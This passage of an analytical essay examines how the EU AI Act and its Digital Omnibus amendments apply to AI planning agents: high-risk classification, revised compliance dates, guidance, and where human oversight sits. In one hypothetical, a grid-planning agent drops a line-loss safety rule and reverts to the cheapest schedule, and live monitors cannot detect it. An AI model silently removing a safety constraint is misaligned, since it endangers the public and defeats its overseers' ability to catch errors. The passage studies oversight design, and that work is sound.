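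Whether Annex III covers a staffing agent depends on whether the agent chooses between individuals. The annex includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. This covers an agent that picks the six fastest packers from their records, but not one that only decides plant B needs six people on Thursday. If the agent is covered, the employer must inform the workers and their representatives before using it.

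The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only do preparatory work, but, according to Cuatrecasas, the draft doesn't count a specific recommendation as preparatory. An agent that names the six packers therefore couldn't rely on this exemption just because a manager signs the rota. A system that profiles individuals can't use any of the exemptions.

SAGE runs in Detroit, but a similar agent sold to European hospitals would probably be a high-risk medical device. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements, including those on logs and oversight, where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

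An agent that controls pumps in a chemical plant may come under machinery law, which the Omnibus moved to a separate part of Annex I. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, based on a list that includes logging and human oversight. The list omits Article 26, which contains the duty to assign a trained overseer, so that duty may not carry over.

### Dates and guidance

The duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for products in Annex I from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in November, confirms the new dates and advises companies not to expect another extension, because the dates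 no longer depend on when the standards are ready.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus doesn't directly address whether replacing an agent's language model is a significant change. A grid operator that installs an agent in November 2027 may well want a newer model a year later, and the agent could then behave quite differently even if the rest of the software stayed the same.

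Official guidance is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. These guidelines help a company decide whether its agent is high-risk, but don't explain how to oversee it. The Omnibus also calls for guidelines on Articles 12, 14 and 26, but sets no deadline. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14.

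### Where the person must stand

Article 14 doesn't specify whether someone must approve a planning agent's plan before it takes effect. It is much more detailed about remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The operator of a grid agent could choose a confirmation step, an approval before each action or monitoring with a stop button, and argue that any of these is proportionate to the risk.

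This flexibility is justified because an approval process that suits tomorrow's schedule would be far too slow for an overloaded line. But it also lets a company put the overseer where oversight is cheapest, even if the overseer can't see errors there.

Suppose the agent that plans the two power stations drops the rule that the grid must survive the loss of a line, and goes back to the cheapest schedule. An operator watching the live grid sees both of A's lines well below their limits. The operator may have good training, full authority and a working stop button, but has no reason to press it until one line fails and the other overloads. Someone who had to approve changes to the model would have seen that the rule was missing before the solver ran.

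Article 14 requires that the operator be able to detect problems like this one, and a regulator could argue that this operator could not. The company could reply that monitoring was proportionate and that the operator could see every live flow. Until there are guidelines or court decisions, it's hard to know which argument would win.

### Responsibility without control

A formal approver can end up with the blame for a decision they had no real chance to change. Suppose a supervisor had approved that schedule on a screen that showed a cost of 620 and no overloads. After the blackout, the log would list the supervisor as the approver, but it might not include the person who had allowed the agent to remove the rule.

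The Act protects the supervisor to some extent. Its fines target the companies that provide or use the system, and the deployer must give overseers authority and support. Arguably, a supervisor lacks authority if rejecting a plan means missing a cost target, and support if they have 200 approvals to make a day. But the Act doesn't define how much support is enough, and an employer could still discipline the supervisor. A planner in an ordinary supply chain lacks even this protection, because Article 26 doesn't apply.

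The Commission's guidelines on another part of the Act, the transparency rules in Article 50, describe a deployer as taking responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the guidelines add that this responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control". That is fair to a company, which chose the agent and can withdraw it, but it would be unfair to an employee who chose neither the agent nor the approval screen.

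Removing the approver's name wouldn't solve the problem, because each person could then assume that someone else had checked the plan. IAPP argues that an organisation chart is no evidence of oversight, and that a company should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they are allowed to decide, what should make them intervene and whom they can turn to.

The audit trail can also record the conditions under which the person gave approval, such as a saved copy of the screen, the time available and the number of other decisions that day. For the week the lorry broke down, the saved screen would show that the planner had approved a correct plan. After the blackout, it would show that the supervisor couldn't have known about the missing rule, and investigators could ask who had set the agent's permissions.

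These records also let managers monitor the approvers. A manager could, for example, rank planners by speed, which would encourage faster and less careful approvals. If the company used an AI system to evaluate its planners this way, that system would itself come under Annex III.
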